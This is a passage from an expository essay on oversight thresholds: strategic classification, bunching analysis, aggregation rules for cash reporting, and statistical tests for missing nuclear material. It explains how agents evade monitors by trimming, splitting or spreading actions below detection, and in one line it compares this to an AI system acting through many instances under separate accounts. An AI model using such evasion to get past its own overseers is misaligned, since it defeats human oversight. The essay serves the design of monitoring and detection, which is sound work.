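If the bank reports only the 1,160, the government's best policy in the model, with suitable costs, is to investigate about 69% of the reported transactions and 1% of the rest. This takes about 880 investigations and uncovers 124 of the 200 cases of laundering, or 62%. If the bank reports all 10,000, the government learns nothing from the reports and does no better than if the bank had reported nothing. It still carries out about 880 investigations, but it has to choose them at random and uncovers only about 18 cases, or 9%.

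A large enough fine makes the bank report everything. Let q be the probability that a transaction with a good signal is laundering after all, I the chance that the government investigates an unreported transaction, F the fine and c the cost of filing a report. The bank reports a transaction that looks innocent when

q · I · F > c.

Here q is about 0.23% and I is 1%. If a report costs $50 to file, the bank starts reporting everything once the fine exceeds about $2.2 million. If the fine is very low, the bank would rather risk it than pay for monitoring. If monitoring costs $5 per transaction, the fine has to be at least $60,000. The bank monitors its customers and reports only the suspicious ones when the fine is between these two figures.

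Takáts suggested lower fines, a period of immunity for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. He also found that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates more. A bank that fails to report is then more likely to be caught, so the same fine puts more pressure on it.

The American evidence he cited is consistent with the model but weak. FinCEN's fines rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and banks' suspicious activity reports increased faster after 2001 than before. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. But much else changed in those years, including what investigators looked for after the attacks of September 2001.

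In Italy, however, inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This later evidence comes from *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), which used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare how reporting changed at inspected banks with how it changed elsewhere. The result suggests that Italian banks had not yet reached the point where more pressure does harm. It is compatible with the model, in which moderate pressure is useful.

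The currency reports are less vulnerable to this problem than suspicious activity reports. Investigators mostly search them for a name they already have, and extra records do little harm to that search. The problem is much worse when a person has to read each item. If the firm with 10,000 payments a day lowered its cutoff to include the 800 payments of $1,000, its reviewers would have 1,000 payments to check and time for 200. They could give each payment a fifth of the usual time, but then they might no longer recognise a stolen one. If the firm punished staff for every fraud they failed to refer but never for a needless referral, they would probably refer almost everything.

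### Moving the cutoff to allow for manipulation

A lower line captures more actions, and it can also make up for the changes that agents make to escape review. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) studied such changes as a game in *Strategic Classification*. The overseer publishes a rule, and each agent then changes its features if the gain from a better result outweighs the effort or expense of changing. The overseer wants to classify agents by their features before the change. In one example, a school favours children from homes with many books, so parents buy books that nobody reads.

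The agent in that example wants to score above a cutoff and an agent avoiding review wants to score below one, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose a firm gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 100 and wants to review every payment with a true score of 70 or more. Avoiding a review is worth $2,000 to the submitter, and lowering the score costs $100 per point. The submitter will pay to remove up to 19 points, since removing 20 would cost the full $2,000.

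If the firm announces a cutoff of 70, people whose payments have true scores from 70 to 88 will pay to lower the scores to 69 and avoid review. If it announces 51 instead, someone whose payment has a true score of 70 would have to lower it by 20 points to avoid review, which is not worth the money. The firm then reviews every payment it wanted to review, but people whose payments have true scores from 51 to 69 must pay to avoid a review the firm never wanted.

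| Cutoff | Scores of 70 or more that escape | Scores below 70 whose senders pay to escape | Average cost to those senders | Scores below 70 that get a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70–88 | none | none | none |
| 60 | 70–78 | 60–69 | $550 | none |
| 51 | none | 51–69 | $1,000 | none |
| 45 | none | 45–63 | $1,000 | 64–69 |

The averages assume equal numbers of payments at each score.

Real systems use many features, but Hardt and colleagues proved that the problem can still reduce to choosing one number. This works when the cost of a change equals the value of the agent's final state minus the value of its starting state, or zero if the result is negative. The overseer's best rule is then a single cutoff on the scale of costs, which the overseer can find by testing possible cutoffs on past cases. Hardt and colleagues tried the method on spam from a Brazilian social network, using estimates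 of what spammers would lose by changing their messages, for example by removing a link to malware. It beat a standard classifier even with a small amount of gaming and considerable errors in those estimates.

For more general costs, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that even a locally optimal rule is hard to find. Neither result matters much to a firm with one score, because it can test all hundred cutoffs.

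### What the allowance costs honest people

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden of a rule as the average amount that people who deserve a good result would have to spend to get it. In the example, these are the people whose payments have true scores below 70.

Milli and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, any rule that is more accurate than the naive cutoff also imposes a greater burden. As the overseer makes the rule stricter, accuracy rises to a maximum and then falls, while the burden never falls. The sensible cutoffs therefore lie between the naive one (70 in the example) and the most accurate one (51). A cutoff of 45 is worse than 51 for everyone. The best choice within that range depends on how harmful a missed payment is compared with the burden on honest people.

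Milli and colleagues showed that these costs can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap grows as the overseer becomes more accurate. In a payment system, a new supplier with few records might have to pay $200 to remove a point that an established supplier could remove for $100.

In both models, honest people respond to the rule as shrewdly as dishonest ones. In practice, many employees will never think about the review rule or do anything to lower their scores, so the firm will review their payments. If 600 honest payments a day have scores from 51 to 69, lowering the cutoff from 70 to 51 adds 600 reviews a day for a team that can do 200.

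### When the overseer misjudges the agent

To set the allowance, the overseer must know what it costs an agent to change its score. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2024) points out that most research on the subject assumes the overseer knows this exactly. Suppose the firm sets its cutoff at 51, but removing a point costs $50 rather than $100. People will then remove up to 39 points, and payments with true scores from 70 to 89 will escape review. This is slightly worse than the result with no allowance and a correct estimate of the cost.

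The firm can also misjudge what the agent stands to gain. A clerk who would lose $60,000 in a review could afford to remove 599 points at $100 each, but the scale has only 100 points. A cutoff low enough to stop this clerk would make the firm review everything. The allowance is therefore much more useful against a large number of people who each bend the rules a little for similar small gains than against a rare agent with a great deal at stake.

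### When changing the score is free

If an agent can lower its score at no cost, setting the cutoff lower to allow for manipulation doesn't help. Whether the firm sets it at 51, 20 or 5, the agent submits a score just below it. An agent will lower its score by up to its gain divided by the cost per point, and this limit grows without bound as the cost approaches zero. The only cutoff the agent cannot get under is one that sends every payment to review.

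The firm should then give the score no weight and look for signs that are hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues make the same point geometrically. If agents can move freely in some direction, the overseer loses nothing by ignoring that direction. The Treasury's interest in how long a bank has known a customer makes sense because a launderer can't produce ten years of ordinary banking as quickly as he can change the size of a deposit.

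The clerk can type $4,000 as easily as $60,000, but splitting the theft takes more work because each extra payment needs another forged invoice. Lowering the cutoff from $5,000 to just above $1,000 raises the number of forged invoices from fifteen to about sixty. This firm should do that, because it has no honest payments between those amounts and so needs no extra reviews. Lowering the cutoff again, to $500, would force the clerk to forge about 120 invoices, but it would also send 800 more honest payments a day to reviewers who can check only 200.

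## Bunching: measuring how many cases gather just beneath a threshold

To allow for manipulation, an overseer needs some idea of how much there is. Agents are unlikely to report it, but the overseer's records may show it. If agents shrink their actions to stay under a threshold, there will be more cases than expected just below it and fewer just above. Economists call the excess bunching. Much of the early work on it concerned income tax, where taxpayers' incomes cluster just below the points at which the rate rises, but measuring bunching also works for review thresholds.

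### How the estimate works

The firm with 10,000 payments a day has no honest payments near its cutoff, so this example uses a different company. Suppose it reviews every purchase order of $10,000 or more, and an analyst wants to know whether staff keep orders below that amount to avoid review. The analyst sorts a year's orders by size into bins $1,000 wide and counts the orders in each.

The analyst then estimates what the counts would have been without the threshold by fitting a smooth curve to the bins far from $10,000 and extending it through the nearby bins. The fit has to exclude the nearby bins because the spike would pull the curve up and look smaller than it is. In this company, a straight line fits well, with 10 fewer orders in each successive bin.

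| Order size | Orders the curve predicts | Actual orders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,000–$8,000 | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| $8,000–$9,000 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| $9,000–$10,000 | 110 | 170 | +60 |
| $10,000–$11,000 | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| $11,000–$12,000 | 90 | 70 | −20 |
| $12,000–$13,000 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

There are 60 more orders than expected just below the threshold and 60 fewer between $10,000 and $12,000. The simplest explanation is that staff trimmed 60 orders to get them under the threshold.

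Real distributions are rarely straight, so most studies fit a polynomial:

N_j = β₀ + β₁x_j + … + β_q·x_j^q + Σ_k γ_k·1[j = k] + error.

N_j is the number of cases in bin j, and x_j is the bin's midpoint. The sum over k covers only the bins near the threshold. Each of these bins has its own γ, which absorbs whatever is unusual about the bin so that it doesn't affect the β terms. The predicted counts use only the β terms. The excess, B, is the total of actual minus predicted counts just below the threshold, and the gap, H, is the total of predicted minus actual counts just above it.

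The analyst also has to decide how many bins to leave out. A common approach is to set the lower edge where the counts start to climb towards the threshold, then move the upper edge outwards until H equals B. This assumes that every case missing from above the line has moved to just below it. Splitting breaks that assumption, because an $18,000 order that becomes two $9,000 orders adds two cases below the line and removes one from a bin far above it. The method is therefore better at measuring how much people shrink their actions than how much they split them.

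Dividing the excess by the height of the curve converts it to a dollar range. At 110 orders per $1,000, an excess of 60 orders corresponds to a range of $545, as if every order up to $545 above the threshold had been moved below it. But 60 of the 100 orders that the curve predicts between $10,000 and $11,000 are still there. If 60% of staff never adjust their orders, the other 40% must be moving orders from further above the threshold, and the range widens to $545 / 0.4, or about $1,360.

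### Spanish firms below €6 million

Since 1995, a special unit of Spain's tax authority has monitored firms with annual revenue above about €6 million. Tax rates and paperwork are the same above and below this threshold, but the unit has more auditors per firm, and they are more experienced. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, used the threshold to study how firms respond to closer monitoring alone. Their 2015 working paper of the same title covers 285,570 sets of annual accounts from 1995 to 2007 with revenue between €3 million and €9 million.

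The counts have a clear spike just below €6 million. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimate an average cut in reported revenue of €94,000, or 1.6%, across all the firms that might have gained from moving below the threshold, including those that didn't move. Other reasonable choices of curve and excluded region give between €89,000 and €108,000. The estimate for the firms that did move is much less precise, between €276,000 and €520,000. The higher figure is the distance above the threshold at which the actual counts rejoin the curve, so it is closer to a maximum than an average. The lower figure implies that about two thirds of the firms expected just above the threshold were still there, although they could have escaped the unit by reporting slightly less.

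A firm can get below the line by selling less or by hiding sales, and the rest of its accounts help show which it did. If the firms in the spike had really cut production, they would be unusually productive for their reported size, so materials and wages would both be a smaller share of revenue just below the line than just above it. If they had only hidden sales, both shares would be larger below the line. Materials are almost 80% of revenue just below the line and 78% just above it, while wages are 10% below and 11% above. That fits firms that hide sales, exaggerate their purchases and pay some wages off the books. The pattern doesn't prove that they do this, because firms choose which side of the line to be on, but a real cut in production can't explain it alone.

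Bunching was also larger in industries where closer monitoring gave auditors more records to check. In industries that sell mostly to other businesses, such as metal manufacturing and transport, the average cut was between €110,000 and €150,000. Customers in these industries keep invoices, which auditors can compare with the seller's accounts. Among retailers, restaurants and hotels, where most customers throw the receipt away, the average cut was only €60,000 to €70,000. Restaurants may well evade more tax than metal manufacturers, as Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez point out, but they have less to fear from closer monitoring. The size of a spike therefore reflects how much people want to avoid the review, which can be a poor measure of how much they are hiding.

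Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez also found no bunching at a separate revenue limit for a lower rate of corporate tax, except in 2004, when the two limits coincided. They infer from this that firms see closer monitoring as very burdensome. But according to their 2017 appendix, the lower rate applied only to roughly the first €90,000 of profit, or €120,000 from 2005. The rate was five percentage points lower, so it saved a firm at most about €4,500 a year, or €6,000 from 2005. Most firms may not have thought that saving was worth the effort of staying under the limit.

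### Czech contracts and the problem of round numbers

After a reform in July 2006, Czech public bodies that expected a construction contract to cost less than 20 million koruna (about $1 million) could invite at least five firms of their choice to bid, instead of opening the competition to everyone. Goods and services had their own thresholds. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied how officials used this freedom. A version of the study that appears as a chapter in Palguta (2016), *Economic Impact of Voting and Procurement Rules*, uses data on more than 45,000 contracts from 2005 to 2010.

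The estimated cost determined which rules applied, and it was very easy to change. Engineers at the public body made the estimate in advance, using standards that nobody enforced, and firms could bid above it. An official could therefore write down 19.9 million koruna and end up paying more.

Among 8,830 construction contracts after the reform, Palguta and Pertold found 581 more than expected within 750,000 koruna below the threshold. Their figures imply that the curve predicted fewer than 200 there, so the actual number was about four times as high. They found another 501 excess contracts for services and 282 for goods. The total of 1,364 is 11% of all contracts that officials awarded under the new procedure. Goods probably had the smallest excess relative to the curve because it is much easier to check what a computer should cost than what a consultant's report should.

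Twenty million is also a round number, and officials like round numbers whether or not there is a threshold. Comparing the data with a smooth curve would therefore count some ordinary rounding as manipulation. To address this, Palguta and Pertold also compared the number of contracts in each bin after the reform with the number in the same bin before it, when the threshold did not exist. This gave lower estimates of manipulation. It assumes that the mix of contracts would have stayed the same without the reform, which seems easier to defend than assuming a perfectly smooth curve. An overseer who has recently moved a threshold can make the same comparison, because a spike caused by avoidance would move with the threshold, while one caused by rounding would stay where it was.

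Palguta and Pertold also looked at who won the contracts. Czech law at the time let companies issue shares that belonged to whoever held the paper, so nobody could trace the companies' owners. Among the manipulated contracts, such companies were three times as likely to win. The data don't cover the quality of the work, so some officials may have used their freedom to choose builders they trusted. But that would not easily explain a preference for companies whose owners nobody can identify.

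### False pollution readings in Gujarat

The researchers in the Spanish and Czech studies had to infer manipulation from the records, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, could check whether the records were true. The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to submit an annual audit that measures what they release into air and water. The plants chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, which suggests that some auditors never took the measurements.

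The auditors' reports contained many readings just below the legal limit. To find out whether these were real, Duflo and colleagues sent engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places, without warning. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings were false reports of compliance. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but Duflo and colleagues found that 59% did. Day-to-day variation in pollution would produce errors in both directions, but the auditors' readings were too low on average.

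Auditors who invented readings could have chosen any number, but Duflo and colleagues suggest that they preferred numbers just inside the limit because a plant that seemed to comply by a wide margin would attract more attention.

The researchers then changed how the auditors worked. Their experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, and they assigned about half of these at random to a new system. Under this system:

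- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees
- the engineers rechecked a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks
- from the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors and as little as 35,000 for the rest.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the drop was not due to the new system attracting more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

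The experiment made all four changes together, so its results can't show which mattered most. The changes also seem to depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would keep winning business despite the rechecks. The lesson for other overseers is to ask who produces the number that is compared with the threshold. Buyers who estimate the cost of their own orders, for instance, have a similar temptation to keep the estimate beneath it.

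### Innocent reasons for a spike

Without independent measurements like those in Gujarat, it is hard to say how much of a spike is dishonest. Spanish firms also bunch, though less, just below €4.75 million in revenue, one of three limits that determine whether a firm must hire a private auditor. An auditor costs €10,000 to €30,000 a year, which Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimate is 4% to 12% of the average profit that such firms report. A firm that turns down a late order in December to avoid this fee adds to the spike without doing anything wrong.

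People may also misunderstand the rule. *Misperceptions of Nonlinear Budget Sets* (Gelber, Jones and colleagues, 2025) uses tax data to study the US Earnings Test, which withholds some Social Security benefits from people who claim them early and earn more than a certain amount. The rule withholds only part of what they earn above the limit, so going slightly over costs very little. But some people think that crossing the limit brings a sudden large loss, so they keep their earnings below it. The paper warns that researchers who ignore such mistakes may greatly overestimate how strongly people respond to the true incentive. A review threshold could produce the same reaction. If staff believe that a reviewed order takes a month when it takes a day, many will stay below the cutoff because of that mistake.

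Even when avoidance accounts for the entire spike, the count doesn't identify the people responsible. In the purchasing example, 60 of the 170 orders just below $10,000 are excess, so an order from that bin has about a 35% chance of being one that somebody trimmed. The count doesn't show which orders are the 60, and some of those were probably trimmed by people in a hurry. An overseer who punished everyone with an order in that bin would repeat the mistake the IRS made with cash deposits.

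The estimate is more useful for deciding where to look. *Procurement with Manipulation* (Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues) found bunching below the thresholds for Italian public works in administrations led by appointed officials, but not in those led by elected ones. A company could similarly calculate the excess for each department. If one department accounted for 50 of the 60 extra orders, a reviewer could read its orders and ask its staff about their size. There might be a good explanation, such as a supplier that sells in lots of $9,500.

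### Mergers below the notification threshold

In the United States, companies must notify the antitrust agencies before they complete a merger above a certain size. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more deals than expected just below the threshold. They also found that these deals more often included payments that depended on later events and extra compensation for the target's managers, such as a job after the merger. Such terms give buyers more room to state a low value for the deal.

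After such mergers, the buyers' share prices, profit margins and product prices rose, and so did those of their competitors. Weaker competition is a more likely explanation than greater efficiency, because a merger that only made the buyer more efficient would normally hurt its competitors.

But the agencies miss more than the deals just below the line. In 2001 an amendment to the law raised the threshold from $15 million to $50 million. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared newly exempt deals with others in a difference-in-differences analysis. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies reacting to the weaker scrutiny.

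This kind of reaction doesn't show up as bunching. After 2001, two competitors with a $30 million deal had no reason to adjust its value, because it was already far below the new threshold. The old threshold had discouraged them from merging at all, and raising it removed that deterrent. To detect this reaction, an overseer has to compare what people do before and after the threshold moves, across the whole range that becomes exempt, because a count of cases near the new threshold would miss most of it.

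Wollmann's result alone doesn't show whether the increase in mergers between competitors harmed anyone. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* describes more direct evidence from US kidney dialysis, where research found that exempt mergers almost completely escaped enforcement, concentrated local markets and led to worse care. Reporting every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have cost about $10 million and produced benefits of about $2 billion. Dialysis may be an extreme case because patients need treatment several times a week and can't travel far for it, so a small merger can leave a town with a single provider.

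In *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, Aggarwal and Baxamusa set manipulation aside by studying unreported mergers in which the target was a public company, which left the parties little room to adjust the size of the deal. These mergers too led to less competition, and to less research and fewer patents than reported ones. They report that the agencies investigated about 8.4% of deals up to $50 million above the threshold and none of those below it.

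A threshold can also miss large cases if it measures size poorly. One of the tests for notification uses the value of the target's assets in its accounts, but accounting rules leave out most intangible assets, such as software or research that a company has developed itself. Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024), in *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital*, estimate that thousands of acquisitions have gone unreported for this reason. The buyers didn't need to manipulate anything to stay beneath the threshold.

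### An agent who leaves no spike

Bunching analysis works best when many people respond to a threshold in the same way, so a single compromised agent is much harder to find. Suppose a buyer at the company with the $10,000 threshold places fifteen fraudulent orders of $9,900 in a year, worth $148,500 in total. The curve predicts 110 orders between $9,000 and $10,000, and a count of that size varies by about 10 (roughly the square root of 110) from year to year by chance. Fifteen extra orders would hardly stand out, especially if 60 innocent ones had already gathered in the same bin.

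Narrower bins would help against a buyer this careless. In a bin $100 wide, the curve would predict only 11 orders, and 15 extra would be obvious if honest staff did not also favour $9,900. But the buyer can vary the amounts. Twenty orders spread evenly between $5,000 and $10,000 would bring in about $150,000 and add only four orders to each $1,000 bin, where the curve predicts between 110 and 150. No test based on these counts could detect that, and the buyer would have to forge only five more invoices than before.

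A smooth distribution is therefore good evidence that most staff aren't avoiding review, but very weak evidence that nobody is. The twenty orders still total $150,000, which the analyst could notice only by adding up each buyer's spending.

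## Splitting and adding up: testing the total instead of each part

The company could catch the buyer who spread $150,000 over twenty orders by adding up each buyer's unreviewed orders and looking into anyone whose total passes a separate threshold, such as $100,000 in a year. Splitting orders into smaller pieces would then no longer help a buyer avoid scrutiny. This only works if the company adds up the right orders and honest buyers rarely reach the same total.

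### What to add together

An aggregation rule needs a time window, a way to decide whose actions to count together, and a list of the kinds of action it covers. An agent can exploit any of these.

If the window is one day, the agent can spread its actions over several days. A longer window prevents that, but honest actions add up too, so the threshold has to rise with the window or the rule will flag everyone.

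If the company adds up each employee's orders, a dishonest buyer can place some orders under a colleague's login, much as one AI system can act through many instances under separate accounts. Adding up a whole department's orders would include those too, but $150,000 might not stand out against the department's ordinary spending.

If the total covers only purchase orders, the buyer can switch to expense claims. Including both makes this harder, but somebody then has to match records from two systems.

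### The one-day rule for cash

The US Treasury added aggregation to its cash-reporting rules in 1987 to deal with customers who split their deposits to avoid a report. The current rule, *Aggregation* in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and the cash paid in, or the cash taken out, totals more than $10,000 in one business day.

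All of a bank's domestic branches count as one, so a customer who deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $6,000 at another in the afternoon triggers a report. Weekend deposits count towards the next business day, so Saturday, Sunday and Monday share a single limit.

However, the customer can deposit $6,000 today and $6,000 tomorrow, or use two banks. Someone could deposit exactly $10,000 at one bank on each of 250 business days, for a total of $2.5 million a year, without triggering a currency report. Only the law against structuring can apply to such a customer.

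The phrase "by or on behalf of" means that a bank must add up cash both by who brings it in and by whose money it is. In an example from FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), someone deposits $5,000 in a personal account and later that day deposits $6,000 in an employer's account. The bank must file a report if it knows that the same person brought in both sums, even though the money belongs to two parties. In another example, employees of two companies deposit $6,000 and $5,000. Banks should normally presume that separate companies are independent, even if they have the same owner. But the bank has concluded that these two are not independent, because they share an address and continually mix their funds, so it must add the deposits together.

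A bank only has to add up the cash transactions it knows about. In FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2001), a ruling on two banks with the same parent company, knowledge means what the bank's staff know or what its existing computer or manual systems allow it to add up. If a customer of one bank deposits cash at the other, the first bank doesn't have to count those deposits unless it knows about them. A bank that improves its systems may therefore have to file more reports, which gives it a reason not to improve them.

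Many banks told GAO that aggregation was one of the hardest parts of the reporting rules, and some found it unclear. When a stranger pays $3,000 into someone else's account, the teller can't know whether the same person will be back with $8,000 in the afternoon. Some banks record who brings in the cash for every transaction. One large bank starts at $500, and three others don't collect this information below $10,000. If one person made small deposits into several other people's accounts, those three banks probably wouldn't add them together.

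Adding too much together also causes problems. One large bank described reports that named more than 750 parties, and some investigators said such reports combine unrelated transactions and make it hard to follow the money. Two banks suggested adding up cash only by the person it is for. That would be simpler, but one courier could then handle cash for any number of people without the amounts being added together.

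The time window can be longer than a day. A related rule for shops and other businesses, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), covers cash instalments on a single transaction or on related transactions, so a buyer can't escape it just by spreading the payments for a car over different days. A company could similarly add up all the orders for one project, however long it lasts.

### Missing nuclear material

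The bank knows exactly how much cash it has counted, but nuclear inspectors work with measurements that are slightly wrong. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) examines what inspectors should do when the plant's operator can choose how to split a theft.

Suppose a plant starts the month with 100 kg of material, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. Its books then show 105 kg. If the inspector measures only 104.2 kg, the remaining 0.8 kg is "material unaccounted for", or MUF. For a starting stock I₀, a net inflow D and a final stock I₁,

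MUF = I₀ + D − I₁.

Without theft, losses or measurement error, this would be zero. In practice it varies around zero even at an honest plant. Avenhaus and Zamir assume that it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that diverting an amount M raises its average from 0 to M. The inspector raises an alarm when MUF exceeds z·σ, where z depends on the false alarm probability and is about 1.645 for 5%. The chance of detecting the diversion is

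1 − β = Φ(M/σ − z),

where Φ(y) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below y.

With several periods, the operator also chooses how much to take in each. The inspector may use any test of the whole series of MUFs, as long as its overall false alarm probability is at most α. The inspector wants to maximize the chance of detection and the operator wants to minimize it, so this is a zero-sum game, as *Game theoretical treatment of material accountability problems Part 1* (Avenhaus and Frick, 1976) had already set out. In the 1994 version, the operator needs a fixed amount, such as enough for a weapon, and has no use for less or for any extra.

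### Twelve monthly balances

Suppose the inspector draws up twelve monthly balances with independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1 kg. The operator wants 6 kg by the end of the year, and the inspector accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole year.

If the inspector tests each month separately, each test can have a false alarm probability of only 0.43%, since twelve tests together then have a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. The alarm level is then 2.63 kg a month. If the operator takes 0.5 kg every month, each test has a 1.7% chance of detecting it, and the chance that at least one test detects it is 1 − 0.983¹², or about 18%.

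Alternatively, the inspector can add the twelve MUFs together and run one test at the end of the year. The total diversion is 6 kg, twelve times the monthly 0.5 kg, but the standard deviation grows only by the square root of 12, to 3.46 kg, because errors in different months partly cancel. The alarm level is 5.70 kg and the chance of detection is about 53%.

| How the operator takes 6 kg | Twelve separate tests | One test on the total |
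|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kg in each of 12 months | 18% | 53% |
| 1 kg in each of 6 months | 29% | 53% |
| 1.5 kg in each of 4 months | 44% | 53% |
| 2 kg in each of 3 months | 62% | 53% |
| 3 kg in each of 2 months | 88% | 53% |
| 6 kg in one month | over 99.9% | 53% |

Separate tests are better against an operator who takes the material in three months or fewer. But an operator who knows about them will take a little every month, so the inspector can count on only an 18% chance of detection. The test on the total gives a 53% chance whatever the operator does.

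Under the earlier condition, β < P / (P + G), separate tests deter the operator only if the penalty is more than about 4.5 times the gain. With a test on the total, a penalty of about 0.9 times the gain is enough. This ignores any burden that false alarms place on the operator.

### Why the inspector can't do better than the total

No other test with the same false alarm probability guarantees more than 53%. Avenhaus proved this in 1986, and the 1994 paper builds on his result.

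To see why, suppose the operator takes 0.5 kg every month and the inspector somehow knows this plan. The inspector then has to decide between two precise possibilities, an even diversion or none. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, the most powerful test compares how likely the data are under each of them. For monthly readings x₁ to x₁₂, the ratio of these likelihoods is

exp(0.5 · (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₂) − 1.5).

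The likelihood ratio depends only on the sum of the readings, so the most powerful test is the test on the total. If the operator splits evenly, even an inspector who knows the plan will detect it only 53% of the time. Testing the total guarantees the inspector that same 53% however the operator splits the amount, so neither can do better.

When errors are independent, the operator's best choice is to take an amount in each period proportional to the variance of that period's MUF, which isn't always an even split. If one month had a standard deviation of 2 kg, the operator would take 1.6 kg in that month and 0.4 kg in each of the others. More generally, the best amount is proportional to the covariance between the period's MUF and the total.

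Errors in real balances are not independent, and this helps the inspector. The stock at the end of January is also the stock at the start of February. If the inspector measures it as 1 kg too high, January's MUF is 1 kg too low and February's is 1 kg too high, so the two errors cancel in the sum. The year's total depends only on the first and last stock measurements and the flows in between. If stock measurements caused all the error in the example, the total would have a standard deviation of 1 kg rather than 3.46 kg, and the test would almost certainly detect the diversion. Adding up payments doesn't bring this extra benefit, because one month's honest spending does not usually cancel the next month's.

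### The price of waiting

If the operator takes all 6 kg in January, a test on the annual total can't raise the alarm until December. Separate tests would almost certainly raise it at the end of January.

The inspector can get most of the benefit of both tests by dividing the false alarm probability between them. With 1% for the monthly tests and 4% for the annual total, the inspector has a 99.8% chance of detecting a theft of 6 kg in a single month before that month ends. The chance of detecting any other split of the 6 kg by the end of the year is at least 49%. This division lowers the chance of detecting an even split by about four percentage points, but it catches a sudden theft eleven months sooner.

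Avenhaus and Zamir also study timing, in a two-period model where the inspector can raise an alarm after either period. If timing doesn't matter and the operator can't change the plan midway, the inspector's best strategy is to wait for the second period's result and then test the sum of the two.

Their second model makes early losses worse for the inspector and lets the operator stop after seeing the first period's MUF. It was too complex to solve exactly, so they computed solutions for a range of values. In one set, the operator's penalty is twice the gain. They raised the harm of an early loss from 0.05 to 0.6, on a scale where the harm to the inspector of a complete, undetected diversion is 1.

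| | Cost of early loss 0.05 | Cost of early loss 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First-period alarm level, as a multiple of the amount the operator needs | 3.28 | 1.72 |
| Share of the diversion in the first period | 50% | 32% |
| Overall false alarm probability | 8.0% | 10.6% |
| Non-detection probability | 61% | 60% |

The inspector becomes quicker to raise an alarm, and the operator takes more of the material later. These two shifts largely offset each other, so the chance of detection hardly changes.

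The operator never uses the option to stop in these solutions, because a first reading high enough to make stopping worthwhile is also high enough for the inspector to raise an alarm. But Avenhaus and Zamir computed only the simplest type of equilibrium, in which the operator either behaves legally or follows one fixed plan. For more than two periods, they expect the operator to abandon a plan after a high enough reading.

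The assumption that a partial diversion is worthless matters more for other kinds of theft. Half a bomb's worth of plutonium may be useless to a state without another source, but a clerk who steals $30,000 instead of $60,000 can still spend it. Such an agent can keep taking money until the risk of detection gets too high, then stop. The overseer therefore needs to know how much the agent can take before it stops, as well as the chance of detecting a theft of a given size.

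### Cumulative-sum tests

An annual total also restarts every January. If the operator in the example takes 0.5 kg a month from July to the following June, each annual total includes only 3 kg of the loss. The chance that at least one of the two annual tests detects it is about 39%, down from 53% when all 6 kg falls in one year, even though two tests are more likely than one to raise a false alarm.

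A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, avoids fixed start and end dates. It keeps a running total, S, and updates it with each new reading x:

S_new = max(0, S_old + x − k).

The overseer subtracts a small allowance, k, each time so that ordinary errors don't build up. If S would fall below zero, the overseer sets it to zero, so a long honest period can't offset a later theft. When S passes a threshold, h, the overseer raises an alarm and restarts the sum at zero.

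With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 2, a series of readings might look like this:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Running total, S | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The alarm comes in period 7, although no single reading is above 1.3.

A test that runs indefinitely will eventually produce a false alarm, so its overall false alarm probability is of little use. It is more useful to measure the average time to an alarm when the agent is honest, which should be long, and when it isn't, which should be short. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, derive these measures from a game with no fixed end. The inspector prefers early detection, the operator prefers late detection, and early false alarms hurt both. If timing doesn't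 matter to either side, the ordinary error probabilities are enough.

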